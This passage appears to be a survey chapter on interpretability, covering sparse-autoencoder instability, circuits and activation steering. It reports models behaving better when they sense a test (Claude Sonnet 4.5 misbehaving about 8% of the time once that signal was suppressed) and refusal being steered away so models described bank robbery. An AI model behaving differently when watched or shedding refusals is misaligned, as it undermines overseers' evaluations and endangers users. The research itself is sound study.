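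An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had reported that its results were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that such results came from smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder, which uses a ReLU and a penalty on the size of activations. They also found more agreement across seeds with that type of autoencoder, and less agreement with larger dictionaries.

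In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 latents, and only the decoder directions had to match. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

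| Type of autoencoder | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of autoencoder also reconstructed the activations least accurately. Training the top-k autoencoders for longer improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of their latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

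Most of the unstable latents seem to matter little. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, and their labels often mentioned fragments of words. The researchers switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than switching off the stable ones did. Seed dependence is therefore a smaller problem for accounting for most of the activation than for making a complete list of concepts.

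### Different directions in the same space

Two dictionaries can share no latents and still describe the same part of the activation. The earlier triangle example had three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Suppose another run finds directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent counts as shared. But either set can build any vector in the plane from at most two latents. For example, (1, 0) is the first dictionary's 0-degree latent with activation 1, or the sum of the second's 60-degree and 300-degree latents, each with activation 1. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary has an advantage, and the starting values determine which one training finds.

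Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents arise this way. In artificial data, they made some features point in all directions and confined others to a plane. Across autoencoders with different seeds, latents for the first kind matched almost perfectly, but latents in the plane had a close match only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the subspace occupied by one run's unstable latents also fitted those of other runs well.

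The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the artificial case because the shared subspace is large. Its effective dimension was around 60% of the whole space, and a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable latent comes from this mechanism.

They also produced more stable dictionaries by pooling the latents of several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the ones that reappeared most often and briefly training the result. The resulting dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, but the method requires training several autoencoders to get one.

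### Larger dictionaries split and merge concepts

The size of the dictionary also changes which concepts appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size gives canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

To test completeness, researchers added single latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the latent repeated information the smaller dictionary already had, so the researchers swapped the overlapping latents instead of adding them.

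Both cases were common. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest latents in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where the "make sure" latent fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, and the larger dictionary's was 13% higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

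Other latents in large dictionaries come from feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had seen a latent for base64 code split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. The sparsity rule helps to explain absorption, the flaw in the earlier example of Paris and the latent for European capitals. Paulo and Belrose describe one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". An accurate description of the word "lion" needs both, but the autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by tilting the "lion" direction to include the initial L. The general latent then stays off. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, list splitting and absorption among the reasons a latent's label can be incomplete.

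Absorption probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption gets worse as training continues, while agreement between seeds improves.

To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. It was trained to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein split into pieces for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The pieces for rugby included sport, Ireland and words that start with R. A language model given only the descriptions of the pieces picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

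This shows that the Einstein direction overlaps with directions for more general concepts, but not that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from them, since any direction can be written as a sum of others in endlessly many ways. The second autoencoder also left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained, and the four wrong options in the test were random latents, which are easy to rule out. But many of the pieces resembled latents from a smaller dictionary, which supports Grindrod's point that larger dictionaries tend to add combinations.

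### Good labels for models that have learned nothing

One possible way to choose between dictionaries is to compare how well people can label their latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on untrained copies with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored how well the labels predicted which tokens activated the latents.

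In the larger models, the labels scored similarly for trained and random weights. They did badly only in a control where the researchers replaced each token's starting vector with fresh noise every time it appeared. The labels may work on random networks because even a random network gives the word "Paris" the same starting vector every time. An autoencoder can then learn a latent that fires on "Paris", and the label "the word Paris" will be accurate. An accurate label may therefore describe a pattern in the text rather than something the model learned in training.

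A different measure, the variety of tokens each latent fired on, did separate the models. In the trained models this variety increased in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while latents in the random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, and that only the average label score fails to show this.

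Seed stability also distinguishes trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the latents' labels could still score well.

### Autoencoders with random parts

A related test keeps the trained language model and randomises the autoencoder instead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, they fixed every latent's decoder direction at a random value and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In a milder version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

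The paper's main result is that such autoencoders nearly match normal ones, with label scores of 0.87 against 0.90 and causal editing scores of 0.73 against 0.72. The editing test changes a fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

These close matches come from the milder version, whose directions are only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned from the data, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so each latent could have learned a good deal. With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores fell to about 0.6.

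The probe result is harder to explain away. The researchers picked the single latent that best detected a property such as sentiment or programming language. With 225 latents active per token, the best latent was right 70% of the time, whether the dictionary's directions were learned or random. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a property by chance, so finding one that does is little evidence that the dictionary reflects the model.

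Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k type recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features. When all features were equally common, the top-k type recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered three of the 3,200 but still explained about two-thirds of the variance.

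Agreement between runs therefore does not prove accuracy. Several autoencoders could all find the common features and miss the rare ones. In GPT-2, the stable latents also fired more often, so a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour might be hard to reproduce even if the model represents it. Features in the artificial data are independent, unlike real concepts. The researchers describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of autoencoders.

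### Two circuits for one small function

The same problem arises for circuits, even in networks small enough to check completely. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, that should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. This function is known as XOR. The network has four hidden neurons:

p = ReLU(a + b), q = ReLU(a + b − 1), r = ReLU(a − b), s = ReLU(b − a)

It answers "yes" if p − 2q + r + s is more than 0.5.

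| a, b | p | q | r | s | p − 2q | r + s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

If a researcher deletes neurons r and s, the network still gives the correct output for every input. The remaining circuit checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. If she deletes p and q instead, the network is still correct, but the remaining circuit detects whether only a or only b is on. The two circuits share no neurons and compute the same function by different algorithms.

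Even the first circuit can be read in two ways. In one reading, p means "at least one input is on" and q means "both are on". In the other, p already holds the answer, because it equals 1 exactly when the answer is "yes". Both readings fit all four rows of the table.

Researchers can tell the two readings apart with an interchange intervention, in which they copy an internal value from one run into another. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 1, and the researcher copies in the value of p from the run with inputs 1 and 0. Then p is 1 and q is still 1, so p − 2q is −1 and the network answers "no". The first reading predicts this answer but the second predicts "yes", so the second is wrong.

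In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on trained networks small enough to list every possible circuit, including one for XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. Many circuits reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. When they used interchange interventions to search for two candidate algorithms, both fitted the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

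The researchers held constant what they wanted to explain and how detailed an explanation should be, so the explanations they found don't differ only in level of detail. But they used a strict standard, counting an algorithm that fits in two places as two conflicting explanations. If one layer passes a value on to the next unchanged, changing it in either layer has the same effect, and few people would call that a conflict. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a researcher has few chances to catch a wrong explanation. A language model has far more inputs to test but also far more possible circuits, and the experiments can't show which difference matters more.

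### When the mapping does the work

In the XOR example, it was easy to read a variable from a neuron. In a large network, researchers often have to search for a mapping between activations and the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network fits any algorithm that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

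A mapping that flexible can act as a lookup table. Suppose a network computes XOR by some unknown method and produces a different activation for each of the four inputs. The mapping can identify the input from its activation and assign the values that any chosen algorithm would have at that point. It can also turn each intervention into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The test then succeeds because the mapping contains the algorithm, even if the network doesn't use it.

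Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They found mappings that passed 100% of the interchange interventions for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The problem goes away if researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. But that assumes the model stores information linearly, and a linear mapping will miss anything stored another way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow. In their experiments, though, the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so a simple mapping that fits is still evidence about the network.

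### Which replies answer which results

Small and large dictionaries can differ without contradicting each other, like a map of a country and a street plan of its capital. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations. This view accounts well for feature splitting, since a latent for base64 and separate latents for its letters and digits can both be accurate. It accounts less well for seed instability, because two runs of the same size have the same purpose and level of detail. It helps there only if the latents divide the same subspace differently, as Gerasimov and colleagues suspect. It doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, who ruled out differences of purpose and detail from the start.

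Preferring simple explanations is a stronger reply to Sutter and colleagues than to anyone else, because a lookup table is a very complicated mapping. But this preference can also mislead researchers. For example, the sparsity rule favors simplicity, so it rewards a dictionary for storing "blue square" as a single latent even if the model represents blue and square separately.

Causal tests also narrow the choice of explanations, as they did for the two readings of p. They can show that the XOR network runs both circuits at once. With inputs 0 and 1, the answer stays "yes" when p is set to 0, which a researcher who knew only about p and q would not expect. But Méloux and colleagues found more than one explanation that fit perfectly under such tests, so passing them doesn't show that an explanation is the only one.

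Defenders of neurons can answer the problem of seed instability by pointing out that the architecture fixes which neurons a trained model has, so everyone who studies neuron 500 in a given layer is studying the same thing. The set of neurons doesn't depend on a dictionary's training seed or size. But this doesn't settle what a neuron means, as the dispute between Cammarata and Nanda over "do it yourself" shows. It also doesn't settle which circuit the network uses, because the competing circuits that Méloux and colleagues found were made of neurons.

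A developer who only wants to predict the XOR network's answers can use either circuit, since both always give the same answers. The choice matters if she wants to stop the network from computing XOR, because deleting p and q would change none of the answers, even though they make up an entire circuit that had passed every test of accuracy.

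## How amplifying and suppressing features changes behaviour

Language models are often easier to influence than the XOR network, which gave the same answers after a whole circuit was deleted. Researchers have altered a model's tone, opinions and willingness to refuse requests by changing a single direction in its activations. Developers can use this control without understanding the model. Researchers also treat it as evidence that the direction represents a concept, but a successful edit alone gives only limited support for that.

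### How researchers obtain a steering vector

The standard recipe, according to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), is contrastive activation addition. Researchers choose one set of examples that show a behaviour and another that show its opposite. They run the model on both, average each set's activations at one layer, and subtract:

v = average with the behaviour − average without it

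Suppose the activations have only two entries. Two formal texts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two informal texts give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (2, 0). The second entry varies from text to text but has the same average in both sets, so it cancels out. Any other average difference between the sets stays in the vector, so if the formal texts were also longer, adding v might make the model's answers longer too.

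*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes four other ways to find a steering direction. One takes the direction along which the activations vary most. Two use the weights of a probe, trained by linear regression in one case and logistic regression in the other. The fourth uses a recursive feature machine, which produced one of the largest sets of steerable concepts so far.

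A good probe can make a poor steering vector. Suppose the length of a text affects both entries equally, while formality affects only the first:

h = (formality + length, length)

The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels length and leaves formality. But when a text becomes more formal, only the first entry changes. Steering with (1, −1) would also lower the second entry, and later layers might respond as if the text were shorter. The difference in means points along (1, 0), which is a noisier detector in this case, but steering with it changes only the first entry.

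A sparse autoencoder provides steering directions without contrasting examples. Researchers steer with a latent's decoder direction, but they still have to find a latent for the concept they want and check that its label is right.

### Adding, clamping and removing

There are three common edits. In the formulas, h is the original activation and h' the edited one.

| Edit | Formula | What it assumes about the concept |
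|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h' = h + αv | It has one direction, which means the same thing in every context |
| Clamp a latent to the value c | h' = h + (c − f)d | The latent's activation f measures it, and the decoder direction d expresses it |
| Remove a direction | h' = h − (h·v)v | Its influence at this layer lies along v, and a reading of zero is neutral |

Steering with a fixed strength α adds the same amount to every token, while clamping a latent to a value c adds more where the latent is weak. With c = 10, clamping adds 10d when the latent is off and 3d when it is already at 7, where d is the latent's direction. These amounts follow from the procedure in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which rebuilds the activation with one latent changed and then adds back the original reconstruction error, so everything except that latent stays as it was.

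Clamping a latent to zero is milder than removing its direction. If the latent is below its threshold, f is already zero and the clamp changes nothing, even if the activation has a reading of 0.4 along the direction. Removing the direction, which requires v to have length 1, would reduce that reading to zero. But zero is unusually low if the reading averages 2 on ordinary text, so researchers may prefer to set the reading to that average.

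The first assumption fails for the days of the week, because a model that arranges them in a circle has no single direction for "later in the week".

Researchers mostly choose the layer and the strength by trial and error. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering and detection, tried 14 strengths for each concept, using five instructions to pick the best one and five others to test it. With every method, greater strength made the models follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, raising the strength far enough also made the concept less visible in the answers.

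### From Golden Gate Claude to 512 concepts

The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic made in 2024 by clamping the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model's answers kept returning to the bridge. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to do the same for the Eiffel Tower with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and warns that it is "not as easy as one might think".

In a paper published in *Science* in February 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania looked for 512 concepts in large language models. The concepts were of five kinds: fears, types of expert, moods, places and personas. To find "conspiracy theorist", they used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. When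 they strengthened that concept in a model that handles both images and text, the model explained the Apollo 17 photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist might.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the work, explain how the recursive feature machine finds its directions. It first trains a predictor that judges whether a concept is present in an activation by comparing it with labelled ones, giving the nearest the most weight. It then calculates a gradient g at each activation, which records how the prediction would change if each entry changed slightly. The gradients go into a matrix:

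M = average of g gᵀ

The machine uses M to redefine distance so that differences along influential directions count for more, then retrains the predictor. After several rounds, it takes the top eigenvector of M as the steering vector. This is the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive overall.

Squaring the gradients in this way prevents opposite effects from cancelling. If g is (2, 0) for one activation and (−2, 0) for another, the average gradient is zero, but M still has a nonzero entry for the first coordinate. The method can therefore find a direction whose effect on the concept changes sign between contexts. Adding a fixed multiple of that direction would then strengthen the concept in some contexts and weaken it in others.

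Beaglehole and colleagues added a separate vector at every layer, whereas Wu and colleagues edited one layer at a time. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics chip and required fewer than 500 training samples. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi and improved a model's translation of Python code into C++.

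The researchers also weakened refusal, after which a model explained how to rob a bank. In the earlier version, a Llama model produced Social Security numbers after steering removed its refusal, and online checking services accepted them as valid. UC San Diego says it is unclear whether the numbers were real, and the result doesn't show that the model had memorised anybody's number.

The researchers write that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable." This is encouraging for control, though they could not test closed models such as Claude. It doesn't mean that larger models are easier to understand, since a more capable model might just be better at producing coherent text despite crude changes to its internal representations.

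### Steering a model while it trains

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, represent character traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes how to compute one. Researchers prompt a model to answer questions in a persona, such as an evil assistant, and use a second model to discard answers that don't show the trait. They collect answers without the trait in the same way. They then average the activations of the model they want to steer over all the answer tokens in each set. The vector is the difference between the two averages.

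Subtracting a persona vector while the model runs should weaken the trait. Developers can also add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards, which is called preventative steering. Suppose a model starts with a reading of 1 along the sycophancy vector, but the training data contain so much flattery that fitting them requires a reading of 5. Ordinary training would change the weights until they raised the reading to 5. If developers raise it by adding the vector themselves, the weights need to change little to fit the data. When developers stop adding the vector after training, the reading falls back to about 1.

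*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, who helped develop persona vectors, favour preventative steering because the model keeps more of its abilities. They did not test whether it affects the model's refusal of harmful requests.

Pushing towards a desired behaviour during training seems to work less well. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers pushed a model towards refusal during training, then measured how it responded to the refusal vector at different strengths. The vector had become less effective, and recomputing it from the trained model only partly restored its effect. The researchers suspect that when the training data teach the opposite of what the vector promotes, the model learns to counteract the vector. In the simple example above, its weights would learn to subtract the 4.

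### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Steering can also put a model in a state that developers can't easily create with a prompt. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, and telling it "this is not a test" could make it more suspicious. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, suppressing the internal signal for being tested raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%.

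Outside researchers can try this on open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies six such models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one beginning "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They derived a direction at each layer from the contrast between the two, and used it both as a probe and as a steering vector.

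Such short prompts make a clean contrast, but they leave some doubt about what the direction represents. It might track whether the model treats the conversation as a test, or only whether the text mentions an evaluator. The two could differ in a realistic test that never mentions an evaluator, which is where developers most need the method to work.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

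If a developer wants a model to talk about baseball, she can simply ask it to. Wu and colleagues tested whether steering could do better. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope, an earlier collection of Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, and tried to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

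score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. A model that talks about baseball but ignores the question therefore scores low. The researchers also used AUC to measure how well most of the methods detected each concept in a text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
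| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A method would average 0.24 if 12% of its answers were perfect and the rest scored zero. Prompting's average rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means stayed at about 0.24. This is in tension with the *Science* paper's finding on size, but two models, each steered at only two layers, are weak evidence of a trend.

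*Mind the Coherence Gap* reports a similar result for Goodfire's Auto Steer, which selects features automatically. Across ten steering goals and two Llama models, plain prompts produced the intended behaviour strongly without making the answers less coherent. Steering alone produced less of the behaviour and lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. Using both shifted behaviour the most, so steering may still be useful alongside a prompt.

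Wu and colleagues attributed the autoencoders' low scores partly to the feature labels, which often described particular words and missed broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in May 2026 with a paper whose full title includes the claim that autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines". They report scores close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, though prompting still scored higher.

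Their main change was to the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a very low estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. They also clamped the latents instead of adding a fixed vector, and tested each latent at 20 strengths on 20 instructions.

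They also say that they chose a strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one value for all of them. But the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this probably explains little of the improvement. Greater sparsity probably explains little of it too, since less sparse autoencoders did about as well.

The choice of latents probably explains more. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than randomly chosen ones, even with their old labels. AxBench measured how well an ordinary labelled latent steers, while the new study measured the best-matched ones. A large dictionary could easily contain some excellent steering directions and many poor ones.

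The comparison with LoRA is also less direct than it appears, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the simpler labels, and LoRA might have improved too. They don't recommend their method for products. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research, as a causal check on labels.

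All these comparisons used requests that a model is willing to carry out. This favours prompting, since developers train models to follow instructions. Steering is more useful when the model would refuse the instruction, as with the bank robbery, or when no instruction could produce the desired state, as with test awareness.

### What a successful edit proves

Researchers may switch off part of a model to test whether it causes a behaviour, or to suppress a behaviour they already know it causes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point out that the operation is the same in both cases. An edit that suppresses a behaviour well may still be poor evidence that the part it switched off causes that behaviour.

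In a simple example, three small models write formally when a score reaches 3. Their internal values x and y are both zero on informal prompts. A researcher has found x and wants to know whether each model uses it to produce formal text.

| How the model computes its score | Values on formal prompts | Score after adding 3 to x on an informal prompt | Score after removing x on a formal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
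| score = x | x = 3 | 3 | 0 |
| score = x + y | x = 0, y = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| score = the larger of x and y | x = 3, y = 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding to x makes all three models write formally, so this experiment can't distinguish them. The second model doesn't use x in its ordinary formal writing, even though the researcher can use x to make it write formally. Removing x identifies the first model but doesn't separate the other two. To separate them, she has to record x on ordinary formal prompts, where it is 0 in the second model and 3 in the third.

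The strongest cases therefore combine recording, removal and amplification, as the tests of the Arabic latent in Anthropic's one-layer model did.

AxBench shows that a method can detect a concept well but steer the model poorly. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering vectors. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested directions from fine-tuning on 11 tasks and found that they steered well but were much less useful for detecting the concept. Directions from recursive feature machines did both reliably, which makes them better candidates for something the model itself represents.

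A steering vector can also change behaviour by pushing the model into a state it never enters on its own. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) splits a steering vector into a part that lies within the space of the model's normal activations and a part that lies outside it. The researchers estimate that space from 500 prompts and try to keep the outside part small, because it may make the output incoherent. If the outside part causes the change in behaviour, the experiment also shows little about how later layers usually work, only how they react to unfamiliar input.

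Suppressing a behaviour doesn't show that the model has no other way to produce it. Developers can remove a direction permanently by editing the weights so that no layer writes along it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed refusal from five models this way, then trained the models further on harmless data. When this training had the models imitate example answers, the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. For example, if the edit had cut refusals from 90% to 10%, they would have risen back to about 65%. Yet the further training had reversed only 0.4% of the edit to the weights.

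Refusal had therefore returned through a different mechanism. The models may have had this mechanism before the new training, or the training may have created it, and the experiment doesn't show which. When the further training instead used rewards based on human preferences, the edit lost only 2% of its effect, so a developer who checked only that case would have thought the removal was permanent.

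The same limits apply to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise to 8% shows that the model can misbehave in situations where it otherwise behaved well, which is enough reason for a developer to investigate. To conclude that awareness of the test had been preventing the misbehaviour, the developer would also need to know that edits of equal size in unrelated directions don't have the same effect. The 8% figure also doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves with real users, because its activations aren't edited in those conversations.

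## Why steering is unreliable and has side effects

A steering vector can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual prompts. Early studies mostly reported averages, which hid the problem.

### One vector, opposite effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors made by contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of two-answer questions. Each set concerned one trait, such as a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones. The researchers added the vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how much higher the model scored the answer that showed the trait than the other answer. They then fitted a straight line to the results for each question. In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, which means that the vector had the opposite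 of its intended effect on them.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering lowered the model's preference for the intended answer on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. A lower preference doesn't always change the answer, though. If it falls from 3 to 2.5, the model still gives the intended answer.

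Averages can hide such reversals. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations for the two answers. Suppose this difference is (3, 0) for six of ten training prompts and (−2, 1) for the other four, so the vector is (1, 0.4). Suppose also that the vector's effect on a prompt is its dot product with that prompt's difference. The effect is then 3 on the six prompts and −1.6 on the four, with an average of 1.16. Under this assumption, the average effect over the training prompts always equals the squared length of the vector, so it can never be negative, however much the differences vary between prompts.

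Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better when the differences for individual prompts pointed in similar directions. They also worked better when activations with and without the trait formed separate groups along the vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, measures this separation as

d′ = distance between the two group averages / typical spread within a group

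If the two groups' averages are 2 apart and each group has a spread of 0.5, d′ is 4. Assuming both groups are bell-shaped, about 2% of each lies closer to the other group's average. If the spread is 2, d′ is 1 and the share is about 31%. Developers can calculate both predictors from the training activations before steering.

More examples of the same kind would not help much, because vectors from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples were already almost identical. Changing the format of the training prompts did change the vectors, and some pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.07. The formats still worked about equally well on average, so good results with one vector don't show that the model represents the trait along that direction.

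Some of the variation in how well steering works has nothing to do with the trait being steered. Tan and colleagues randomised whether answer A or B showed the trait, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Some vectors still worked better when B showed the trait, and others when A did. Even when balanced data keeps a preference for a letter out of the vector, it can't make the model respond equally to the vector in both cases.

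The vectors mostly still worked when the researchers added new instructions to the prompt, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This limits their value, because developers mostly want steering for behaviour that a model does not normally show.

Braun and colleagues conclude that adding the same vector to every activation is often too simple to match how a model represents a trait. A more flexible edit has the form h' = Wh + b, where the matrix W makes the change depend on the activation h. One such method, MiMiC, chooses W and b so that activations without a property take on the same average and spread as activations with it. Braun and colleagues did not test whether such edits are more reliable. Their results come from multiple-choice answers by a single model released in 2023, and steering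 may affect longer text differently.

### A method that works on one model may fail on the next

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, question sets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen 1.5, which suggested that reliability depends more on the behaviour than on the model. But the experiments compared only two models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found large differences between models.

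Two of the methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. After "hot, cold" and "big, small", for instance, a model usually completes "fast" with "slow". A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with such examples. A task vector is the activation at one layer after the model has read the examples. The researchers inserted these vectors while the model processed prompts without examples and measured its accuracy on 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation. They compared this with the same model's accuracy when given five examples.

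| Share of the five-example accuracy exceeded | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, tuned | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% of model-task pairs | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The tuned figures are optimistic because they come from searching for the best layer, strength and number of heads for each pair. For a model with 32 layers, the search covers 2,048 settings. Even with this tuning, nearly half of the pairs stayed below 90%.

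Function vectors rely on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task. On the capitals task, steering had no effect on Mistral 7B until the vector included 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, about half of the model's heads.

The third method, DoLa, changes the output probabilities rather than the activations. It favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that facts emerge gradually in the later layers. On a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32%, but it made no difference to Llama 3 8B and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers became more probable at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one could not separate them.

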